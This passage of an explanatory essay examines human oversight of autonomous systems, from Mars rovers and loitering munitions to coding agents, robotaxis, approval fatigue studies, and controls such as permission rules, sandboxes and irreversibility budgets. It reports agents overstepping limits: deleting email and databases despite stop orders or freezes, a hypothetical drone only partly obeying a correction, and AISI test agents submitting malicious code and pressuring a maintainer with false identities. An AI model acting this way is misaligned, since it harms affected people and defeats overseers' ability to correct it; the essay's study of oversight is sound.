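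In December 2025, AI took over part of the planning on Earth as well. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had Anthropic's model Claude examine images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the drive commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the Perseverance rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Its route on the second drive closely matched the planned one.

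Two successful drives are too few to show how often such plans would fail. In these drives, Claude did the work of the human route planners, AutoNav still handled the terrain between waypoints, and engineers could take as long as they needed to decide whether to reject the plan. That check is especially valuable because a mistake on Mars may be permanent. R&D World reports that the Spirit rover became stuck in soft soil in 2009 and that NASA eventually gave up trying to free it.

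### A link that carries too little, or closes

Commands are usually short, but an operator can need a great deal of information to choose them. A narrow link may therefore carry her commands but very little of that information.

Perseverance ran into this problem in late 2026. The rover normally sends its data by UHF radio to orbiters, which relay it to Earth. On 30 October the main radio stopped sending the regular pings that the rover's computer uses to check that the radio is working, according to Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026). The computer switched to the backup radio and shut down everything non-essential. Engineers later found that the backup was transmitting at about half its expected power and took both radios out of use.

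The rover could still communicate directly with Earth, but this route carries far less data, so the engineers stopped its scientific work and photography to leave room for diagnostic information. David (2026), in *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity's Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues*, reports a video presenter's warning that without a repair the mission would be "seriously crippled", even though its operators could still send commands.

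A narrow link can delay the information an operator needs to choose a command. The connection between a rover and an orbiter can carry up to 2 megabits per second, and at that rate a one-megabyte picture takes about 4 seconds to send. A link a thousand times slower would take more than an hour. The operator would then have to choose a command without the picture or wait for one that shows the scene as it was over an hour earlier.

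The direct route also closes for about 12 hours each day, when Mars's rotation turns the rover out of sight of Earth. Orbiters can normally relay commands for some of that time, but not while both relay radios are off. If an operator thinks of an urgent command just after the rover has turned away, the 12-hour wait delays it far more than the 12.5 minutes the signal takes to travel.

The original fault also shows why some responses have to happen on board. The rover's computer changed radios after 25 missing pings, or about 100 seconds of silence, when a message about the first missing ping would still have been on its way to Earth.

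### Jamming and onboard targeting

Engineers can predict when Mars's rotation will interrupt a link, but an opponent with a jammer chooses when and where a link fails. A jammer transmits noise on the receiver's frequencies to drown out the real signal. The pilot of a radio-controlled attack drone most needs the camera feed and controls during the last part of the flight, when defenders also have the most reason to jam them. If the drone can recognise and follow its target with its own camera, it can still hit the target after losing the signal at that stage.

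The effect of jamming depends on what the weapon does when it loses its signal. A weapon with a human in the loop needs approval before it attacks, so jamming stops it. A weapon with a human on the loop attacks unless someone objects, and because jamming blocks the objection, the weapon then acts without supervision. Since jamming can stop weapons that need approval, armies have a reason to let weapons proceed without a signal. But a drone that carries on despite enemy jamming also carries on when its own operator is trying to call it off and can't get through.

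The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air before diving onto a target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions could pursue a target after losing their data connection. A person still flew the weapon for most of its journey and gave up control only for the final dive.

In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight paths even after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. The software could therefore make some of the choices within a group that people had selected.

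Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, may go further. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. Its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator at any stage. Because Ukraine is at war with Russia, its intelligence service has good access to captured weapons but also an interest in how people see them. Reports that the V2U can select its own targets also don't establish how often it has done so.

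A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputed this. Without a connection, nobody could have intervened at that moment, but a person may still have chosen the target earlier.

Drones also use onboard targeting for reasons other than jamming. The Israeli Harpy could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. It could locate them by their transmissions, whereas a drone looking for a parked aircraft has to recognise it from an image.

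### False signals

When a link is jammed, the operator knows something is wrong because the picture breaks up or disappears, but false signals can leave her with a screen that looks normal. An opponent may imitate a navigation satellite so that a vehicle miscalculates its position, or make a sensor detect something that isn't there. Encryption can help confirm that a message came from the vehicle, but not that the vehicle's sensors recorded something real.

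Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, adds a danger specific to agents that interpret instructions. If an opponent misleads such an agent about its surroundings, a genuine command can produce the wrong action. He illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, false sensor data leads three of them to conclude that an important target is nearby. The commander orders them to ignore it. Although every message gets through, only two comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the supposed target.

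The scenario shows how such a failure could happen but is not evidence that it has. It also suggests that an acknowledgement is a poor test of whether a link works. Sahoo compares the change in behaviour that a correction produces with the change the operator intended. By that measure, the third drone scores 0.4, even though it acknowledged the correction.

### When the operator's picture goes out of date

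Even without interference, an operator's beliefs about an agent gradually become wrong, because the agent acts, its surroundings change and small errors build up. Suppose the operator of the underwater vehicle loses contact and estimates its position from its last known speed. If that speed is wrong by 1%, her estimate will be 72 metres out after an hour. An agent's own estimates can drift too, which is why new software lets Perseverance check its position during a drive against maps made from orbit.

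Approvals can go out of date too. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a swarm of drones is launched against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is unclear whether this approval covers searching for each tank.

Sahoo uses the term "state divergence" for the growing gap between an agent's actual state and the operator's idea of it. The gap is harmful because a correction that suits the old state may make no sense in the new one. The blogger who let Claude Code run Terraform's "destroy" command had this problem, since the command would have been reasonable if the record of the infrastructure had still been the one the blogger remembered.

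To limit the gap, Sahoo proposes that agents send summaries of their state at set intervals and after any significant change. He measures how fresh the operator's picture is by the time since the last one:

*freshness = present time − time of last synchronisation*

In his scenario the drones synchronise every 15 minutes, and one that misses a checkpoint may take only actions it can reverse. Elapsed time is easy to measure but can be misleading, because a programming agent may rewrite hundreds of files in 15 minutes and a parked rover may change very little in 15 hours. For software, the number of changes since the operator last looked is probably a better guide. Even frequent summaries help only if they mention the changes that matter and the operator reads them.

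### Why the stop messages failed

An agent can also lose its operator's instructions during a long run. Summer Yue, the Meta director whose agent deleted her email, says the incident began this way. Willison (2026) reproduces her account from February. She had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation so the model can keep working, and her instruction was lost in the process.

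Yue's screenshots show her trying to intervene from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again in capital letters at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and she had to stop it from her computer.

The agent's activity was appearing on her phone, and her replies were appearing in the same conversation, so the phone probably had not lost its connection. The link most likely failed in its last part, between the software that received her messages and the process that was deleting her email.

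OpenClaw's documentation suggests how this could happen. The software queues incoming messages while the agent is busy. A copy of the documentation kept by openskynet, a project based on OpenClaw, lists a default setting called "collect", which holds ordinary messages that arrive during a run and delivers them together when the run ends. If Yue's installation worked this way, the agent would not have received her orders to stop until it had finished the deletion.

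OpenClaw could also treat certain phrases as stop commands, but Yue's may not have been among them. Within days of the incident, OpenClaw (2026) published release notes for a test version that added "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact words "do not do that" to the list. Both match messages that Yue had sent. The notes don't mention her, but the additions suggest that earlier versions had handled these phrases as ordinary conversation. A stop phrase still has to stand alone, so a longer sentence containing the same words might not work.

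The default has since changed. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a message sent during a run now normally reaches the agent before the model makes its next decision. Any command already running finishes first, so such a message could not interrupt a single 9-second deletion like the one at PocketOS. Users can also set new messages to abort the run, or use a separate stop command. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a similar division in its programming agent, where queued messages wait for the current turn to end and a Stop button interrupts it. Typing "stop" into the chat box of such an agent may therefore only add a message to the queue.

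## Can a person with enough time and a good link still fail to intervene?

A person with plenty of time and a perfect link may still do the wrong thing or fail to act. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute to decide, but they did not know what they were looking at. Control also depends on the operator's knowledge and skill, and automation tends to weaken both.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a person with enough time and a good link can still fail to intervene. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people whatever they could not automate. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching when almost nothing happens, and at taking over a job they have not done by hand for months. The failure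 is also likely to be unusual, since the machine handles the routine ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

### Looking without understanding

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies it, divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. An operator can do the first but fail at the other two.

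*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues, 2018) showed on a test track that a person with enough time and a good link can still fail to intervene. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road, and the driver had to intervene. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

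An eye-tracking camera would have rated these drivers as attentive. They had probably come to expect the car to deal with whatever appeared, so they saw the object without realising they had to act. People who supervise software agents can develop similar expectations. Research cited by Mitchell and colleagues found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

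### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft while monitoring its gauges. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, and the computer usually was. When the computer failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

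These were students in a laboratory, with no lives at stake, but expertise does not make people immune. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI.

Skipping checks is sometimes reasonable. If a machine is right 99 times out of 100, someone who checks every answer spends most of their effort confirming correct answers. But a supervisor who never checks won't catch the one answer in a hundred that is wrong.

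### Skills that fade

Casner et al. (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. An operator may therefore feel competent because she can still do the manual part of the job, even if her thinking skills have declined.

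*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that doctors can lose skill quickly after they start working with AI. The Polish study covered four centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

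### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US listed shares, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Its staff had about 45 minutes to stop them and a working connection to the system. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, describes how they failed.

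A technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still present on the eighth server. When orders with that setting arrived, Power Peg started again. It should have stopped trading once it had filled each customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it depended on and never retested the function. Knight's system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second. The firm lost more than $460 million.

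Staff could have noticed the fault before any of this happened. Starting at about 8:01 am, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where the position came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

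The technology team searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which let Power Peg start on those servers too. They had intervened in time to prevent some of the losses, but made matters worse.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the system without knowing what was wrong with it. But this would have interrupted a system that normally handled at least 1% of trading in listed US shares, and Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to accept that. Herrmann's ranking of interventions suggests that stopping a process generally requires less understanding than correcting it, so an organisation can decide in advance when staff should stop a system they do not understand.

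### How many agents can one person supervise?

Knight had a whole team dealing with one faulty system. Companies that run many agents usually want the opposite, with one person supervising several. Robotics researchers estimate how many a person can handle with a measure called fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long an agent can work well without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it:

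*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If an agent can work for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. The operator helps one agent, spends 2 minutes on each of the other five, and returns to the first just as its 10 minutes run out. No agent has to wait, but the operator is always busy.

The calculation assumes that the agents take turns. If all six need help at once, the last one waits 10 minutes and the average wait is 5. Even unrelated requests will sometimes overlap. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 2.8 minutes with six agents and 45 seconds with three. An agent that can safely pause may be able to wait 2.8 minutes, but a car stopped in a junction probably can't.

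Interaction time should also include the time the operator needs to recover her situation awareness. If she needs an extra minute to work out what each agent has been doing, fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 4. The formula does not measure how good her decisions are. An operator who approves everything unread has a very short interaction time, so she appears able to supervise very many agents.

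### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo's remote assistance staff answer questions from its robotaxis' software, which can use or reject their advice. The staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. About 70 of them were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars each, although some will have been parked. By the fan-out formula, if an average request took one minute, a car would have to manage without help for 42 minutes at a time.

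Outsiders can't check how close the real figures are to this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their staff intervene.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation arrived in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog.

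Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

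Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stops there of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers as well as those involving traffic lights.

The power cut undermined the fan-out calculation in two ways. Cars that normally needed little help could now need it at one junction after another, so their neglect time fell. And because the outage affected hundreds of cars at once, their requests arrived together. The cars also had a human in the loop, so they stayed where they were until someone answered. Waiting is a safe default for an email program, but a car stopped at a busy junction can be a hazard.

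The overload also affected the people trying to clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed others because staff were busy with the emergency.

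Answering the requests one by one may not have been enough. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its present scale. It could employ enough people for the worst hour of the year, but most would have little to do the rest of the time. Instead, it has tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights triggers an alert.

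The quality of remote staff's advice matters as well as its speed. All seven companies claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this claim.

### Approval fatigue

A programming agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and users eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic later reported a figure of 97%.

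Many users turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that bypasses the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests bypassed.

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because the dangerous command never ran.)

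Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers who encountered it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who encountered it after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on other people's code, and might have been more careful with their own. The fall from 17% to 5% is evidence of fatigue, but people who click fastest may be more likely to reach a fiftieth request, which would exaggerate the effect. Even so, the rate was only 17% when testers had barely had time to tire, so most of the failure was there from the start.

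Data from ordinary use are more encouraging. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does between a user's instruction and its next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble.

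That is plausible, but interruptions are a loose measure of supervision. If experienced users set longer tasks, each turn gives them more opportunities to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how many dangerous actions users stopped or missed.

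A fall in interventions is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed it less.

### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent takes over work that would have helped its user learn or maintain the relevant skills. The user then understands less of what the agent produces, relies more on shortcuts such as whether an explanation sounds fluent, and approves the output more readily.

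Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could affect the agent itself, though they do not demonstrate that it has happened. Developers often train and evaluate models on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may favour such summaries even if no developer intends it, making the next mistake harder to spot.

Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust to them. The rise in interruptions among experienced users gives the critics some support, because it suggests that people do change how they supervise, but it does not show that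 they keep the skills to supervise well.

### What vigilance caught

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. It ran the test 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against misuse off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it.

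The maintainer refused. In another case, a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through "human vigilance", with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped the agent.

For up to three days, the people running the test did not know that they needed to intervene. The agent's activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI learned of it on the morning of the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The test itself was not monitored for this kind of behaviour as it ran. Once alerted, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour.

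The maintainer had a much easier task than the operators: judging one proposed change to a familiar project, with no obligation to accept it. The operators had long records from 122 runs, most of which went as planned. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

### Making the job possible

The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would make an operator's task more like the maintainer's. They fall into six groups.

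| Remedy | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation | Automation bias |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together | Approval fatigue |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Managers plant known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them | Lapses that nobody notices |
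| Training and practice | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Fading skill |
| Workload limits | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Tiredness |
| Role design | The reviewer gains nothing from an approval | Pressure to say yes |

Some evidence supports asking people fewer, larger questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they suggest that people read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends asking for human decisions at defined points, chosen based on how risky and reversible an action is, because nobody can approve every step of a long task.

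However, a plan only helps the user judge the actions it lists. No plan for the routine task at PocketOS would have mentioned deleting the live database, because the agent chose that step after running into a problem. Users who approve plans therefore still need protection against actions outside the plan.

The Singapore document also proposes relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This saves attention for the cases that need it, but creates the conditions Bainbridge described, in which people seldom intervene and are poorly prepared when they must. An organisation that relaxes approvals would also need to give people practice at intervening, which takes up some of the working time the agent was supposed to save.

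The other remedies have drawbacks too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the data to judge performance, and reviewers could learn to satisfy the measure without doing the work, for example by leaving a request open longer without reading it. Planted errors are harder to get around. They may also make reviewers more attentive, since a reviewer who finds a bad command every day has more reason to look than one who finds one a year.

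A company can separate the person who wants the work done from the person who checks it, and can rotate its reviewers, but someone using an agent alone at home can do neither. Their most practical remedy is probably to reduce the number of decisions by restricting what the agent can do without asking.

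## What can people settle before the agent runs?

Suppose the owner of a small company wants an AI agent to pay its bills. She first has to decide whether an agent should do this job. If so, she can restrict it to invoices that match an existing order, and to one bank account that holds no money for wages. She can set its access to expire every Friday, and let it pay existing suppliers but not add new ones. She can cap its spending at £500 per payment and £3,000 per week. She also has to decide what evidence she needs before she lets it run, such as a trial in which the agent processes last year's invoices without paying them.

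These decisions are all prior control, which McDermid distinguishes from intervening while a system operates. With the weekly cap, the owner doesn't have to predict whether the agent will pay a forged invoice, misread a decimal point or pay the same bill twice. None of these mistakes can cost her more than £3,000 in a week, as long as the bank enforces the cap and the agent can't change it. The drawback is that a legitimate bill for £600 has to wait for her.

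In a large organisation, different people make these decisions, sometimes years apart. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) lists the stages at which Australia controls autonomous weapons. Law and government policy constrain the design from the start. Testers then establish what the weapon can and can't do, and the people who will use it train and qualify. Next, the government and the military choose weapons for an operation and set their parameters, and the government approves the deployment. Finally, commanders settle the targets and the rules of engagement. Some omissions are hard to repair later. For example, a commander can shorten a mission but can't add a self-destruct mechanism that the designers left out.

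### How much evidence is enough?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. The company's owner might claim that the agent can't lose more than £3,000 in a week. This is true only if the bank refuses payments above the cap, the agent can't raise the cap, and the agent can't access any other account. She can check the first condition by attempting a payment that is too large, the second by inspecting the account's settings, and the third by searching the agent's computer for stray passwords. PocketOS would have failed the third check, since its agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file.

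The burden of proof grows as people lose the ability to intervene. McDermid explains in the University of York article that if people can intervene, the safety case has to show that they will have the time, knowledge and skill to do so, and that they will actually do it. If the system relies on an automatic off switch, the case has to show that the switch detects trouble in time in every scenario of use and that shutting down is itself safe. The case is hardest to make for a system that must keep running until it reaches a minimum-risk state, because it has to operate safely while parts of it are failing. A car may need to do this for tens of seconds, while a ship may need several days to reach port.

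McDermid says that if an operator gets all her information from the system, the system needs about as much supporting evidence as one with an automatic off switch.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the burden grows. Suppose people will accept serious harm on one mission in 10,000. If a supervisor catches nine out of ten dangerous errors, the agent can make one such error every 1,000 missions. Without a supervisor, it can make only one every 10,000. A rule of thumb from statistics links these rates to testing:

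*if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3 ÷ n*

The supervised agent therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the unsupervised one about 30,000. The supervisor's success rate needs evidence too. In Anthropic's study, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. A supervisor who caught errors at that rate would reduce the number of trials needed from 30,000 to only about 26,000.

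The trials also have to resemble real missions, which is usually harder to arrange than running many trials. McDermid expects regulators to approve many assurance cases, as they already do for other complex systems, but notes that regulators will need the knowledge and skills to judge them.

### Limits for cars and weapons

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive itself, including the type of road, the weather and the other road users. Outside those conditions, a human driver is responsible. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) propose adding values and social norms to the technical conditions, and call the result a moral operational design domain. For example, people may decide that a car shouldn't pass a school at the speed limit as the children come out, even if it is technically able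 to.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that sets similar boundaries for weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) deals with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. The user supplies a general profile of the target, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, but doesn't choose which object will trigger a strike and probably won't know exactly when or where it will happen.

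The ICRC argues that the laws of war still require a person to judge whether each attack is lawful. Since she can't do this after activation, she has to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. She also has to allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

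The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as warships, radars and missiles. A warship is still a military target when the weapon reaches it, but a house is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and they may leave after someone activates the weapon. A soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds, by surrendering or collapsing from a wound, which is one reason the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would also ban any whose effects the user can't understand and predict, which is likely to include some that learn after activation.

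The other limits concern how long and over what area the weapon operates, how many times it can attack, and whether civilians are present. Where feasible, someone must also supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it. Otherwise, it must destroy or disable itself.

Most of this has precedents in the law and use of weapons. A 1907 treaty required certain sea mines to become harmless once the side that laid them lost control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition is designed to find and attack a single object and can both self-destruct and deactivate itself. The ICRC says that armed forces use most autonomous weapons against a narrow range of targets and away from civilians, but that they are beginning to loosen these constraints.

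The history of landmines suggests that limits sometimes fail. In 1980 and 1996, states agreed to restrict how armies used mines, with measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stayed active. Most of them then decided that these restrictions did not protect civilians enough from anti-personnel mines, and banned those mines altogether in 1997.

### Limits for software agents

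Each of the ICRC's limits has a rough counterpart in software.

| Kind of limit | Autonomous weapon | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Only objects that are military by nature | Only certain files, tools or payees |
| Area | A defined stretch of sea or land | One folder, or a computer sealed off from the rest |
| Duration | The weapon disables itself after a set time | Access expires at the end of the task |
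| Scale | A maximum number of attacks | A cap on spending or on records changed |
| Situation | No civilians present | A test environment with no live data |

In Claude Code, for example, the user can write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or make the agent ask before using it. According to Anthropic, the program checks the "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches. A user could therefore allow every command of a version-control tool but deny the one that publishes code, and the agent could save its work but not publish it with that command. Anthropic says the "deny" rules apply even in the mode that bypasses permission requests.

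The surrounding program enforces these rules whether or not the model remembers or obeys them, whereas a written instruction only influences what the model tries to do. This difference would have mattered in two of the earlier incidents. Replit's agent deleted the data despite instructions to respect a freeze, and Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction when software shortened their conversation.

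A rule about one tool does not cover every way of doing the same damage. If a user blocks the command for deleting local files, the agent could still tell a cloud provider to delete a database. Claude Code therefore also offers a sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach while it runs. At PocketOS, the most useful limit would have been a token that could only manage web addresses, with Railway's servers rejecting any attempt to use it for a deletion. A limit is generally hardest to get around when it is enforced by the system that would be harmed, such as the bank, the cloud provider or the database.

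### A budget for actions that cannot be undone

An agent can stay within every one of these limits and still do lasting damage through a series of small steps. To catch this, Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action has a score from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a file, to 1, for something that nobody can undo. The scores add up as the agent works:

*irreversibility used = sum of the scores of all actions so far*

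When the total reaches a limit a person set, the agent has to pause until someone authorises it to continue. Here is how a budget of 2.0 might work for an office agent, with invented scores.

| Action | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 40 files | 0 | 0 |
| Moves a folder to the recycle bin | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Emails a quotation to a customer | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cancels an order with a supplier | 0.6 | 1.2 |
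| Publishes a new price list | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Emails a quotation to another customer | 0.5 | 2.1 (pause) |

None of these actions looks alarming by itself, but together they commit the company to a lot. Sahoo's formula counts actions the agent has already taken, so the agent pauses only after it has exceeded the budget. A designer could instead check before each action whether it would exceed the budget. Sahoo would also have the agent show a person its planned actions and their projected total.

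The budget is much worse at preventing a single disaster. In Sahoo's invented surveillance mission, each drone has a budget of 5.0. Transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon is one of his examples of an action that scores 1, so an agent with that budget could do this five times before it had to pause. Even at the maximum score of 1, the deletion at PocketOS would have used only half of a 2.0 budget. A workable version would also need a rule requiring approval for any single action above a certain score.

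Someone also has to get the scores right, and the right score for an action depends on the circumstances. At Railway, the same deletion would once have needed two different scores, because users could undo a deletion only if they had made it through the website.

Sahoo also gives groups of agents a shared budget. Each of his eight drones has its own budget of 5.0, which makes 40 in total, but the group's limit is 25, so they reach it after using about 3.1 each on average. This could be useful for teams of software agents, whose actions may be harmless individually but cause harm together.

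The idea is untested, and Sahoo acknowledges that his measures still need calibrating. A budget that is too small would interrupt people constantly and recreate approval fatigue, while one that is too large would seldom stop anything.

### Signing for the agent's decisions in advance

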